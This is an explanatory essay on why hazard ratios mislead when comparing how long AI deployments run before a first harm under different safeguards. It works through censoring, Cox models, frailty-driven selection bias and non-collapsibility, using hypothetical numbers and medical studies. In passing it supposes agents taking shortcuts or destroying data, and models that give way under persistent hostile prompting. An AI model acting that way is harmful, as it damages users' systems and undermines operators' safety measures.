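# Why hazard ratios mislead when comparing delayed harm across AI systems or safeguards

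## Time to first harm and what a hazard ratio measures

A hazard ratio compares how quickly members of two groups experience some event, such as death, relapse or mechanical failure. It is the rate of the event in one group divided by the rate in the other, counting at each moment only the members that have not yet had the event. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) describes it as the most common effect measure for time-to-event data. Nearly all of the theory behind it comes from medicine, but researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI systems, with a model's first wrong answer as the event instead of a patient's death.

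In AI safety, an operator might run an old safeguard, such as an output filter, on several hundred deployments of an AI agent and a new safeguard on several hundred others. A deployment here is whatever the operator follows until its first harm, whether a running instance, an agent run or a conversation. A few deployments cause harm in the second week, a few in the fifth month, and most have caused none when observation ends. Someone must then decide which safeguard is safer, and by how much. The share of deployments that caused harm is a poor guide because it counts a harm on the first day the same as a harm on the last, and a deployment that ran for two days without harm the same as one that did so for two hundred.

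Tests of well-behaved models may end with no harm observed in almost every case. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that produces an unsafe output about once in a million samples, and a tester who can draw perhaps ten samples per prompt. At that rate, roughly one prompt in 100,000 would produce an unsafe output during testing.

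### Survival, hazard and censoring

Let T be the time from the start of a deployment to its first harm. Harm-free survival, S(t), is the probability that T is greater than t. Cumulative incidence, F(t), is the probability that the first harm has occurred by time t. It equals 1 − S(t) if nothing else, such as retiring the system, can end the deployment first. Both have every deployment that started in the denominator.

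The hazard, h(t), has a shrinking denominator. It is the rate of first harm at time t among the deployments still harm-free at t:

h(t) ≈ P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ, for a very short interval Δ.

This is a rate per unit of time and can exceed one. A hazard of 3 per year means that harm-free deployments fail at a pace which, if it lasted, would use up half of them in under three months. Adding up the hazard from the start gives the cumulative hazard, H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, suggest thinking of as the number of events each individual would have had by time t if the event could repeat. Survival follows from it directly:

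S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

If the hazard is constant at λ, then S(t) = exp(−λt), and the group has a half-life of about 0.69/λ. Ord proposed such a half-life for AI agents in 2025, but Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the success curves behind the proposal are also consistent with a hazard that rises within a task.

Conversations and agent runs advance in turns, and in discrete turns the hazard is an ordinary probability: h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t), the chance that the first harm comes at turn t if none has come before. To survive t turns a deployment must get through each of them, so the chances multiply:

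S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, analysed conversations with nine language models in this way. Each conversation began with a correct answer, followed by up to eight hostile prompts, and the event was the first answer inconsistent with the original. If the hazard were a constant 5% per turn, S(8) would be 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, so about a third of conversations would fail within eight turns.

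If a conversation gets through all eight turns without harm, the analyst knows only that T is greater than eight. Statisticians call this censoring, because observation stopped before any harm occurred. Most of the observations in a data set can be censored. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) ran 84,540 agents through a 20-step task modelled on the marshmallow test, in which an agent could take a small reward at any step or hold out for a larger one. About five in six held out to the end, so their time to failure is unknown.

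Standard methods can use such records only if subjects who leave observation are as likely to have a later event as those who remain. Clark and colleagues give the withdrawal of worsening patients from a trial as a case where this condition fails. By analogy, an operator who shuts down deployments because their logs look worrying would also break it, since the deployments closest to harm would leave the data just before they could cause any. A fixed limit of eight or twenty turns does not cause this problem.

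Censoring also prevents us from calculating the ordinary average of T, because we don't know how long the survivors would have lasted. We can still calculate an average up to some horizon τ. Medical researchers call this restricted mean survival time, and Royston and Parmar (2013) describe it as the area under the survival curve up to the chosen point. For deployments it is the restricted mean harm-free time, ∫₀^τ S(t) dt, or in discrete turns the sum S(0) + S(1) + … + S(τ − 1). Bogdanov and colleagues report 16.47 steps out of a possible 20.

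### Twelve deployments by hand

Suppose six deployments run under the old safeguard and six under the new one, for at most ten weeks. Under the old safeguard, harm occurs at weeks 2, 5 and 8, one deployment drops out harm-free at week 3, and two reach week 10 harm-free. Under the new safeguard, harm occurs at weeks 6 and 9, one deployment drops out harm-free at week 4, and three reach week 10 harm-free. The risk set at a given time is the set of deployments that are harm-free and still under observation just before that time.

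| Week of harm | Risk set, old | Risk set, new | Safeguard in use | Hazard in that group | S(t), old | S(t), new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | old | 1/6 | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | old | 1/4 | 0.625 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | new | 1/5 | 0.625 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | old | 1/3 | 0.417 | 0.800 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | new | 1/4 | 0.417 | 0.600 |

The two survival columns come from the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies the chances of staying harm-free at each time a harm occurs, given no earlier harm. For the old safeguard these are 5/6, 3/4 and 2/3, which multiply to 0.417, so cumulative incidence at ten weeks is 58%, compared with 40% under the new safeguard. The raw shares, three in six and two in six, are lower because they include the two dropouts as if they had stayed harm-free to the end.

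The old safeguard's curve is at 1 for two weeks, 0.833 for three, 0.625 for three and 0.417 for two, so the area under it is 7.2 harm-free weeks out of ten. The new safeguard's curve is at 1 for six weeks, 0.8 for three and 0.6 for one, so the area is 9.0 weeks.

### What the Cox model estimates

The table yields no hazard ratio directly. In each week with a harm one group has a positive hazard and the other has none, so the ratio for that week is either zero or infinite. Analysts get round this with a regression model that Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, introduced. With Z = 0 for the old safeguard and Z = 1 for the new one, the model is

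h(t | Z) = h₀(t) × exp(βZ).

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, in this case the hazard under the old safeguard, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio (HR). An HR below 1 favours the new safeguard. The analyst makes no assumption about the shape of h₀(t), which may rise, fall or fluctuate.

The estimate comes from one calculation at each harm. Given that exactly one member of the risk set failed at that moment, how probable was it that the failure fell on the deployment that did fail? With n₀ old and n₁ new deployments at risk, the answer is 1/(n₀ + n₁HR) for a particular old deployment and HR/(n₀ + n₁HR) for a particular new one. The baseline hazard multiplies the top and the bottom of each fraction and cancels, which is why nobody has to specify it. For the twelve deployments the product of the five fractions is

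1/(6 + 6HR) × 1/(4 + 5HR) × HR/(3 + 5HR) × 1/(3 + 4HR) × HR/(2 + 4HR),

and it is largest at an HR of about 0.47. (The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 2.8, so five harms establish almost nothing. The example is only there for the arithmetic.)

This product depends only on the order of events. If the first harm under the old safeguard had come in the first hour instead of at week 2, every fraction would be the same and the estimate would still be 0.47, but the restricted mean harm-free time under that safeguard would fall from 7.2 weeks to 6.9.

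A single hazard ratio can summarize the whole follow-up only if the ratio of the two hazards is the same at every time. This is the proportional hazards assumption. In *Cautionary tales of survival analysis*, Gregory, Bolland and colleagues (1997) describe it informally as the better treatment being better in every phase of follow-up, and to the same extent. They also point out that, under this assumption, many subjects with short follow-up are as informative as a few with long follow-up, because an early advantage implies an equal advantage later. They advise caution with the assumption when studying long-term effects. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could run ten thousand deployments for a week and quote the resulting ratio for month six, although no deployment had run that long.

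Studies that count turns often fit a logistic regression to each step instead, as Bogdanov and colleagues do. The exponentiated coefficient is an odds ratio, which *A DAG-based comparison of interventional effect underestimation* treats as the discrete-time equivalent of the hazard ratio. The two ratios are close when harm is unlikely at any one step. If a safeguard cuts the hazard per turn from 5% to 2.5%, the hazard ratio is 0.50 and the odds ratio is 0.49. If it cuts the hazard from 50% to 25%, the hazard ratio is still 0.50, but the odds ratio is 0.33.

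### Why a hazard ratio is not a risk ratio

A risk ratio divides one cumulative incidence by another at a stated time. People commonly read a hazard ratio of 0.5 as though it were one, and conclude that the new safeguard halves the risk of harm. The relation between the two follows in three steps from the definitions. If hazards are proportional, h₁(t) = HR × h₀(t) at every t. Adding up both sides over time gives H₁(t) = HR × H₀(t). Since S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

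S₁(t) = exp(−HR × H₀(t)) = S₀(t)^HR.

The hazard ratio is thus an exponent on survival, and its effect on risk depends on how much risk there was to begin with. With an HR of 0.5, survival under the new safeguard is the square root of survival under the old one:

| Risk by the horizon, old safeguard | Risk, new safeguard | Risk ratio | Deployments spared harm by the horizon, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
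| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.50 | 5 |
| 20% | 10.6% | 0.53 | 944 |
| 90% | 68.4% | 0.76 | 2,162 |

In the last row, most deployments cause harm under either safeguard, and much of the new one's effect is to delay it. If the hazard persists, both risks approach 100% over time and the risk ratio approaches 1, while the hazard ratio stays at 0.5.

In the first row the usual reading is harmless, because cumulative incidence and cumulative hazard are nearly equal when both are small. *Population attributable fraction* gives an example from a health study in Alameda County, California, where a hazard ratio of 1.39 corresponded to a risk ratio of 1.388. It is harder to say how rare an event must be. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) allowed a 2% relative discrepancy between the two measures and found that a five-year risk of 10% was low enough in one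 of its two hypothetical trials but too high in the other. Much AI harm may be rare enough for the approximation, but the failures that researchers provoke in stress tests are too common. Li and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 2.67 between high-risk and low-risk conversations in the more detailed of their Cox models. If those hazards were proportional, about 23% of the low-risk conversations would have failed by the time half the high-risk ones had, a risk ratio of 2.2.

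In a tutorial for cancer researchers, Clark and colleagues write that a hazard ratio can be interpreted similarly to a risk ratio. But in their example, a lung cancer trial, the hazard ratio for relapse was 0.58, while the crude risk ratio was 0.85 (69.2% of patients relapsed in one arm and 81.4% in the other). Their description of the 0.58 is more exact than their general rule, because it refers to the risk at any point in time among patients who have survived to that point.

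Conversely, a risk ratio at a single late horizon can miss a worthwhile delay in harm. Trkulja and Hrabač (2019), in *Hazard ratio*, simulated a cancer trial in which 95% of patients in each arm had progressed or died within three years. The risk ratio was 1.00, so by that figure alone the new treatment would look useless. But the median time to progression or death was 6.0 months on the standard treatment and 17.9 months on the new one, and the hazard ratio was 0.072. In the model, 88.0% of the standard group was free of progression or death at three months. Raising 0.88 to the power of the hazard ratio gives 99.1% for the new treatment. Similarly, a safeguard that postpones harm by a year may be worth having even if it prevents none in the end.

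Neither kind of ratio shows how much risk changes in absolute terms unless the baseline risk is known. Dumas and Stensrud compare two groups of patients with the same hazard ratio of 0.5 but different baseline risks. After five years, treatment had raised survival by 5.8 percentage points in the lower-risk group and by 14.9 in the higher-risk group. An operator weighing a safeguard's cost against the harm it prevents needs absolute differences like these, which a hazard ratio alone cannot provide.

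Dumas and Stensrud would replace the hazard ratio with comparisons of survival or risk at stated times, partly because people misread it and partly because the members still at risk in the two groups become less alike as the frailer ones fail. Bartlett and colleagues argue that the ratio has a causal meaning for the population. In a randomised comparison, the ratio at time t is the failure rate among those who survive to t if everyone receives one treatment, divided by the same rate if everyone receives the other. They warn against reading it as the factor by which each individual's hazard changes, and they accept that survival probabilities or restricted mean survival times may often be a better way to report an effect.

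## Surviving deployments stop being comparable

If an operator randomly assigns two safeguards to deployments, then apart from chance, the two groups start out alike in everything that affects the risk of harm, including things nobody has measured. Cumulative incidence keeps this balance because it is calculated from all the deployments in each group. The hazard at month five is calculated only from the deployments that have survived until then, and the safeguards have affected which ones survived.

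Hernán's *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios* (2010) made this objection widely known in epidemiology. His argument concerns frailty, the unmeasured differences in how prone members of a group are to the event. According to Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, he concluded that when an exposure is truly harmful, the Cox model understates the harm, and the ratios for successive periods fall toward one and may eventually drop below it, as if the exposure had become protective. His example was the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of hormone therapy in which the apparent effect declined over time. For a safeguard that reduces harm, the directions are reversed, so the ratio starts below one and rises.

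Epidemiologists call this built-in selection bias. Neither random assignment nor a larger sample removes it, because it comes from the definition of the hazard.

### How survival links the safeguard to frailty

Bartlett and colleagues explain the problem with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For deployments, the diagram has four points: the safeguard, frailty, survival to time t, and survival to just after t. The safeguard and frailty each have an arrow to both survival points. An arrow also runs from survival to t to survival to just after t, because a deployment that has already caused harm cannot become harm-free again. No arrow joins the safeguard and frailty, because random assignment made them independent.

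The arrows from the safeguard and from frailty meet at survival to t, which makes it what epidemiologists call a collider. Two causes of the same effect can be unrelated in the whole population yet related among the cases where the effect occurred. A deployment that is still harm-free after five months was probably robust to begin with if it had the weaker safeguard, but if it had the stronger one, it may well be frail and have been protected. So the safeguard and frailty are no longer independent among survivors, and comparing survivors' hazards across safeguards mixes the safeguard's effect with a difference in frailty.

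The link arises only if the safeguard has affected survival before time t. Stensrud (2018) points out in *Interpreting Hazard Ratios* that if a treatment has no effect on anyone, selection is the same in both groups and the usual test of "no effect" stays valid. Frailty alone therefore cannot make a useless safeguard look useful or harmful. It also doesn't distort the comparison before a delayed effect begins. Once a safeguard starts to work, frailty distorts the apparent size of its effect and, in some cases, the apparent direction.

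The problem is worse when observation starts late. Stensrud's main example is genetic research, where people carry a gene from conception but often enter a study in late adulthood, after some of the frailest have died. By analogy, an operator who starts logging harms five months after launch never observes the two groups of deployments while they are alike.

### A safeguard that halves every hazard

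Bartlett and colleagues describe a hypothetical trial in which half the patients carry an undiscovered genetic risk factor. The same numbers can apply to deployments. Half the deployments are frail, with a hazard of 0.5 a month under the old safeguard, and half are robust, with a hazard of 0.1. The new safeguard halves these hazards to 0.25 and 0.05. Under either safeguard, each deployment's hazard stays constant over time, and nobody can tell the two types apart.

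Each group starts with 500 deployments, 250 frail and 250 robust. Under the old safeguard, exp(−0.5 × 5), or 8%, of the frail deployments are still harm-free at month five, which leaves about 21 of them alongside 152 robust ones. Under the new safeguard, exp(−0.25 × 5), or 29%, of the frail deployments are still harm-free, which leaves about 72 alongside 195 robust ones. Frail deployments make up 12% of the survivors in the old group and 27% in the new.

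A group's hazard is the average of its two types' hazards, weighted by each type's share of the survivors. Bartlett and colleagues derive this in *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026), a preprint of the same work. At month five, the hazard is 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.1 ≈ 0.148 for the old safeguard and 0.27 × 0.25 + 0.73 × 0.05 ≈ 0.104 for the new one, so the ratio is 0.70. The other rows below follow from the same four hazards.

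| Month | Frail share of survivors, old | Frail share of survivors, new | Hazard, old | Hazard, new | Observed hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 31% | 40% | 0.224 | 0.130 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 12% | 27% | 0.148 | 0.104 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 6% | 20% | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 2% | 12% | 0.107 | 0.074 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.03% | 2% | 0.100 | 0.054 | 0.54 |

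An analyst who saw only the first seven months might well conclude that the safeguard was wearing off, even though it halves every deployment's hazard throughout. After seven months, the ratio returns toward 0.50, because the new group also runs out of frail deployments and the ratio among the robust ones is 0.50.

Halving every hazard makes a group's make-up change half as fast. The new group at month ten has the same frail share, 12%, as the old group at month five. So at any given date, the hazard ratio compares the old group with a new group that is only half as far through the same selection.

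Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that they contrived their example to make the problem visible, using a common event and a fivefold difference between the types. Dumas and Stensrud compare two groups of patients whose yearly hazards without treatment are 0.025 and 0.075, only a threefold difference. The hazard ratio in the combined population still moves away from 0.5 after the second year.

### When the ratio points the wrong way

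When frail and robust deployments differ more in hazard, the same safeguard can appear to increase harm. Suppose that under the old safeguard frail deployments have a hazard of 2 a month and robust ones 0.02 a month, and that the new safeguard again halves every deployment's hazard.

| Month | Cumulative incidence, old | Cumulative incidence, new | Observed hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
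| 1 | 44.2% | 32.1% | 1.07 |
| 2 | 51.0% | 44.2% | 2.28 |
| 3 | 52.8% | 49.0% | 2.31 |
| 6 | 55.7% | 52.8% | 0.63 |

At month two, fewer deployments have caused harm with the new safeguard than with the old one, but the hazard ratio is about 2.3. If each group started with 1,000 deployments, the old group has about 9 frail and 480 robust deployments left, while the new group has about 68 frail and 490 robust. Each frail deployment causes harm at a rate of 1 a month under the new safeguard, half the rate under the old one, but the new group has more than seven times as many frail deployments left. The observed hazard ratio is above one from roughly the end of the first month to the middle of the fifth, though no deployment would be safer under the old safeguard at any time.

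If robust deployments cannot cause the harm, so that their hazard is zero instead of 0.02, the ratio does not come back down, and by month four it is about 27. In this case, every frail deployment eventually fails under either safeguard, so the new one only delays the harm. When the delayed harms occur, few frail deployments remain in the old group to fail at the same time. A high late hazard can therefore result from a successful delay.

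### Frailty that varies by degrees

Post, van den Heuvel and Putter (2024), in *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models*, put the argument in a general form. Give each deployment a frailty U that multiplies its hazard, and suppose the new safeguard multiplies the hazard of every deployment by the same factor r. They prove that the observed ratio at time t is

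HR(t) = r × (mean frailty of survivors under the new safeguard) / (mean frailty of survivors under the old one).

If r is below one, frail deployments last longer under the new safeguard, so the fraction is above one and the observed ratio is higher than r. If r is above one, the observed ratio is lower than r. In the first two-type example, the new group's survivors at month five are on average 1.41 times as frail as the old group's, so the observed ratio is 0.5 × 1.41 ≈ 0.70.

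How the fraction develops depends on how frailty is distributed. Statisticians most often assume a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over the positive numbers. Stensrud notes that it is easy to work with, and that frailty among long-term survivors tends toward a gamma distribution even when it began as something else. Set the mean of U to 1 and call its variance θ. The density of U at the start is then proportional to

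u^(1/θ − 1) × exp(−u/θ).

Let λ(t) be the hazard under the old safeguard of a deployment with a frailty of 1, and Λ(t) the cumulative hazard that goes with it. A deployment with frailty u survives to t with probability exp(−uΛ). To get the distribution of frailty among survivors, multiply the starting density by this probability:

u^(1/θ − 1) × exp(−u(1/θ + Λ)).

This is again a gamma density, with the same exponent on u but a faster decline. Its mean is (1/θ) / (1/θ + Λ), which simplifies to 1/(1 + θΛ). The observed hazard under the old safeguard is therefore λ/(1 + θΛ). Under the new one the cumulative hazard is rΛ instead of Λ, so the observed hazard is rλ/(1 + rθΛ). Dividing the second by the first gives

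HR(t) = r(1 + θΛ) / (1 + rθΛ).

At the start Λ is zero and the ratio equals r. As Λ grows, the two ones become negligible, rθΛ remains above and below the line, and the ratio tends to 1. It cannot pass 1, because

1 − HR(t) = (1 − r) / (1 + rθΛ),

which is positive at every time if r is below one. With r = 0.5 and θ = 1, the observed ratio is 0.53 by the time 10% of deployments under the old safeguard have caused harm, 0.67 when half have, and 0.91 when 90% have. If θ is zero, all deployments are equally frail and the ratio remains at r.

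With two types of deployment, the hazard ratio can cross one because the mean frailty of survivors can fall much faster than in the gamma model while the last frail deployments are failing. In the gamma model, mean frailty is roughly 1/(θΛ) once the cumulative hazard Λ is large. A group with half the cumulative hazard then has survivors about twice as frail, and never more than twice, which at most cancels a safeguard that halves the hazard. At month two of the two-type reversal example, survivors in the new group were 4.6 times as frail on average as those in the old, which more than outweighs the halving. With equal numbers of each type and a safeguard that halves every hazard, the ratio crosses one if the frail hazard is more than about twelve times the robust one. The example with a fivefold gap was below this threshold, so its ratio stayed below one and never rose above 0.73.

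The limit is different for other frailty distributions. Post and colleagues consider an inverse Gaussian distribution, for which the observed ratio tends to the square root of r. They also consider a compound Poisson distribution, in which some individuals cannot have the event, and for their version the ratio tends to one over the square root of r. If a treatment cuts every hazard to a third, the observed ratio would end at 0.58 in the first case and 1.73 in the second, compared with 1 under gamma frailty. Stensrud uses the compound Poisson case to warn that a late hazard ratio may have the wrong direction as well as the wrong size.

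### What frailty could mean for AI deployments

None of these papers is about AI, so applying their findings about patients to deployments is an inference. Deployments can differ in frailty even when they run the same model with the same weights, because a deployment's hazard also depends on its circumstances, and those differ.

One such circumstance is task difficulty. An agent migrating a production database has more opportunities to destroy something than an agent summarising memos, and an agent that repeatedly runs into errors may take shortcuts it would not take on an easy task. Difficulty probably varies by degrees, so a gamma distribution may be a reasonable first guess.

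User intent may fall roughly into two types. Most users never try to obtain a harmful output, while a few try persistently. If the hazard is a hundred times as high in conversations with persistent users, this resembles the reversal example, although the frail share would be far smaller than half. Intent can also change during a conversation, whereas the models above treat frailty as fixed from the start.

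Restricting an agent's tools can rule out some harms. An agent with read-only permissions cannot delete a customer's files through its file tools, however long it runs, but an agent with a shell and write access can. For that kind of harm, some deployments in the population have a hazard of zero, and that is when the observed hazard ratio can end up on the wrong side of one.

Operators usually know which tools they have granted, and they can estimate a task's difficulty. Once the analysis accounts for these factors, they no longer count as frailty. Post and colleagues expect this to narrow the gap between the observed and causal ratios, but to require more data and more modelling decisions. User intent is harder to measure, and some variation will always remain unknown.

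Post and colleagues explain that when each subject can have only one event, researchers cannot distinguish frailty from an effect that changes over time, because different combinations of the two produce exactly the same survival curves. Groups of subjects with the same frailty can, at least in theory, provide the missing information. Stensrud proposes using identical twins, assuming they share their frailty, and asking how much a person's chance of survival rises if their twin has survived. An AI developer has an advantage over a medical researcher here, because it can run the same task, with the same tools and instructions, as often as it likes.

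Suppose half of all runs under the old safeguard are harm-free at some step limit. If all runs were equally frail, two runs of the same task would both be harm-free a quarter of the time. If both are harm-free a third of the time instead, the gamma model gives a frailty variance θ of 1. Stensrud then recovers the underlying ratio from the observed one with

r = HR(t) / (1 + θΛ(1 − HR(t))).

In this example θΛ is also 1, so an observed ratio of 0.67 corresponds to an r of 0.50. The correction still depends on the assumed gamma shape and on the safeguard having the same proportional effect on every task. Repeated runs also cannot reproduce a live user, who reacts to what the system does.

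### Safeguards that work better for some deployments

So far r has been the same for every deployment. In practice, a filter that blocks obvious requests for malware might stop many careless users but no skilled ones. This causes a second kind of selection, because the deployments that benefit most from the new safeguard are more likely to survive under it.

Post and colleagues define a causal hazard ratio for this situation as the average hazard if every deployment had the new safeguard, divided by the average hazard if every deployment had the old one. Both averages cover the whole starting population instead of only the survivors. If deployments differ only in the factor by which the new safeguard multiplies their hazard, the observed ratio is the average of that factor among deployments still harm-free under the new safeguard. This average falls over time, so the new safeguard comes to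 look better than it is.

The resulting error can be large. In one of their examples, an exposure triples the hazard on average but halves it for 5% of individuals. The others fail sooner, so the long-run survivors in the exposed group all come from that 5%. The observed hazard ratio therefore starts at 3, passes through 1 and ends at 0.5. If the exposure were a new safeguard, an operator who looked only at the late data would conclude that it halved the hazard.

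For a safeguard that helps on average, selection on frailty raises the ratio and selection on response lowers it, so the two may partly cancel. Post and colleagues give an example in which the observed ratio first falls below the causal one and later rises above it. By varying the distributions of frailty and response, they show that the same observed ratio, whether above or below one, can arise from a causal ratio on either side of one. An analyst therefore cannot treat an observed ratio as a cautious estimate of the true effect without assumptions that the data cannot test. This holds even if the observed ratio is constant, because Bartlett and colleagues note that selection and a changing effect could happen to offset each other, though they think this unlikely.

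### Subtracting hazards instead of dividing them

An analyst can avoid the problem by subtracting one hazard from the other instead of dividing, but only if the new safeguard changes the hazard of every deployment by the same absolute amount. Post, van den Heuvel and Putter (2022), in *Bias of the additive hazard model*, credit Aalen, Cook and Røysland (2015) with showing this.

Suppose it lowers each hazard by b, so that a deployment with hazard u under the old safeguard has u − b under the new one. Its probability of surviving to t is then

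exp(−(u − b)t) = exp(−ut) × exp(bt).

The factor exp(bt) is the same for frail and robust deployments, so it raises the number of survivors without changing their proportions. If a safeguard lowers the hazards in the first two-type population from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.45 and 0.05, frail deployments make up 12% of the survivors in both groups at month five. The observed difference in hazard is exactly 0.05 then, as it is at all other times.

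A safeguard that halves every hazard does not meet this condition. It lowers the monthly hazard by 0.25 for frail deployments and by 0.05 for robust ones. But the observed difference at month five is 0.148 − 0.104 = 0.044, which is smaller than the reduction for either type. In the reversal example, the difference has the wrong sign at month two, because the observed hazard is 0.057 a month with the old safeguard and 0.130 with the new one.

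The hazard difference can mislead even if the safeguard's effect is unrelated to frailty. In another example from Post and colleagues, an exposure raises the hazard by 1 for half the population and lowers it by 0.1 for the other half. The observed difference starts at 0.45, which indicates harm, turns negative at about time 2.1, and ends at −0.1. The exposure's effect on each individual never changes. The difference turns negative because the individuals the exposure harms fail sooner, leaving mostly those it protects, so it would be a mistake to infer that the exposure first harms and later protects.

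Many AI safeguards also seem unlikely to lower every deployment's hazard by the same absolute amount. No safeguard can lower a hazard of 0.02 by 0.05, and where the harm is rare, most deployments probably have hazards close to zero. An operator can't check this condition directly, because each deployment runs under only one safeguard and its hazard under the other is unknown.

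## The ratio depends on what was adjusted for

Suppose the operator can now tell frail deployments from robust ones because frailty is determined by task type, which the operator records. As in the earlier example, half the deployments are frail and the new safeguard halves every hazard. A Cox model that includes task type gives a hazard ratio of 0.50, while one that omits it gives about 0.58 if every deployment is followed for five months. More data would make both estimates more precise, but they would still differ.

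Here 0.50 is the conditional hazard ratio, which compares deployments of the same type, and 0.58 is the marginal hazard ratio, which compares the two groups as a whole. A measure is non-collapsible if its conditional and marginal values can differ without confounding. *A Note on the Noncollapsibility of Rate Differences and Rate Ratios* (Sjölander, Dahlqwist and Zetterqvist, 2016) starts with the odds ratio, which typically changes when an analyst conditions on a covariate (a recorded characteristic) related to the outcome, even if the covariate is unrelated to the exposure.

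Didelez and Stensrud (2022), in *On the logic of collapsibility for causal effect measures*, call a measure collapsible if its overall value is a weighted average of the subgroup values. They call it strictly collapsible if the overall value also equals the subgroup values whenever those agree. Dumas and Stensrud use "strictly collapsible" a little differently, for a measure whose overall value is the average of the subgroup values weighted by each subgroup's share of the population. The hazard ratio meets none of these definitions.

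Dumas and Stensrud show this with two hypothetical breast cancer trials. In the first, the hazard ratio is 0.5 for half the patients and 1 for the other half, whose tumours do not respond to the treatment. The overall ratio in the first year is 0.83, which is a weighted average of the two. It is higher than the simple average of 0.75 because the second half have twice the hazard without treatment and so count for twice as much. The second trial is the one with a threefold difference in hazard between two groups of patients. The hazard ratio is 0.5 in both groups, but the overall ratio rises to 0.514 by the fifth year. The difference is small, but it shows that the overall ratio is not a weighted average of the groups' ratios, since any such average would be 0.5.

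### Why risks average and hazard ratios do not

For the two types of deployment, the figures at month five are as follows.

| | Frail | Robust | All deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative incidence, old safeguard | 91.8% | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| Cumulative incidence, new safeguard | 71.3% | 22.1% | 46.7% |
| Difference in percentage points (from unrounded figures) | 20.4 | 17.2 | 18.8 |
| Risk ratio | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
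| Hazard ratio, Cox model over five months | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Each group's cumulative incidence is the average of its two types' cumulative incidences, weighted by each type's share at the start. Random assignment made each type half of both groups, so the overall difference of 18.8 points is exactly the average of the differences within the two types, 20.4 and 17.2 points.

The risk ratio is also a weighted average, but it weights each type by its share of the deployments that would cause harm under the old safeguard. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2019) discusses these weights. Of the deployments that would cause harm by month five under the old safeguard, 70% are frail, so the risk ratio is 0.70 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.56 ≈ 0.71.

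Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) explain in *Making apples from oranges* why no such weights exist for the hazard ratio. Within one type of deployment, a hazard ratio of 0.5 turns a cumulative incidence of x under the old safeguard into 1 − (1 − x)^0.5 under the new one. This lowers the incidence from 91.8% to 71.3% for frail deployments and from 39.3% to 22.1% for robust ones, so the average under the new safeguard is 46.7%. Applying the formula to the average under the old safeguard, 65.6%, gives 41.3% instead. The two results differ because the formula is a curve. Getting from 65.6% to the true 46.7% would require an exponent of 0.59, close to the Cox estimate of 0.58. For risk differences and risk ratios, the corresponding formula is a straight line, so averaging before or after applying it gives the same result. Daniel and colleagues add that any model that keeps probabilities between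 zero and one needs some curvature, because a straight line can't guarantee that they stay in that range.

They also credit Sjölander and colleagues with showing that non-collapsibility and built-in selection are two aspects of the same phenomenon. The odds ratio is non-collapsible because it is defined on a nonlinear scale, whereas the hazard ratio becomes non-collapsible because each hazard is conditional on past survival. The marginal and conditional hazard ratios therefore agree at month zero, and they agree throughout if either task type or the safeguard has no effect on harm.

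### Non-collapsibility is not confounding

If an operator tends to put the new safeguard on the hardest tasks, the two groups differ from the start, and an unadjusted comparison gives a biased estimate of the safeguard's effect. This is confounding, which random assignment prevents. Non-collapsibility remains after random assignment because it is a mathematical property of the hazard ratio. Didelez and Stensrud wrote their paper partly to correct a claim that odds ratios and hazard ratios bring confounding back into randomised trials.

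Both can be present at once, as in a simulation by Daniel and colleagues. Exposure multiplied each person's hazard by 2.7, and a second characteristic also raised the hazard. The researchers assigned exposure at random in one version and made it more common among people at higher risk in the other.

| Assignment of the exposure | Unadjusted ratio | Marginal ratio, free of confounding | Conditional ratio |
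|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| More common at higher risk | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

In the second data set, adjustment lowers the ratio from 3.5 to 2.7. Confounding had raised the marginal ratio from 1.9 to 3.5, and non-collapsibility accounts for the gap between 1.9 and 2.7. An analyst who saw only the drop from 3.5 to 2.7 might attribute it to confounding alone. With random assignment, there is no confounding to remove, but adjustment still raises the ratio from 1.9 to 2.7. Researchers often decide whether a covariate is a confounder by checking whether adding it changes the estimate, but this check is unreliable for hazard ratios because they can change without confounding.

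### Two teams test the same safeguard

Suppose two teams each run a randomised comparison of the same new safeguard with the same old one, on the same mix of tasks, for five months. One team adjusts for task type and publishes a hazard ratio of 0.50. The other does not and publishes 0.58. Neither result is biased, though readers may suspect an error or conclude that the safeguard did worse in the second test. *Effect modification in anchored indirect treatment comparisons* (2020), a comment on medical trials, calls such a gap "not bias but a by-product of using a different adjustment set". Applying this to safeguards is an extrapolation from research on patients, though the arithmetic is the same.

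Averaging the two figures gives 0.54, which is neither the ratio within task types nor the ratio for the whole population. Didelez and Stensrud find it particularly concerning that medical meta-analyses pool hazard ratios in this way. Dumas and Stensrud warn against a related mistake, comparing the adjusted ratios of observational studies with the unadjusted ratios of randomised trials.

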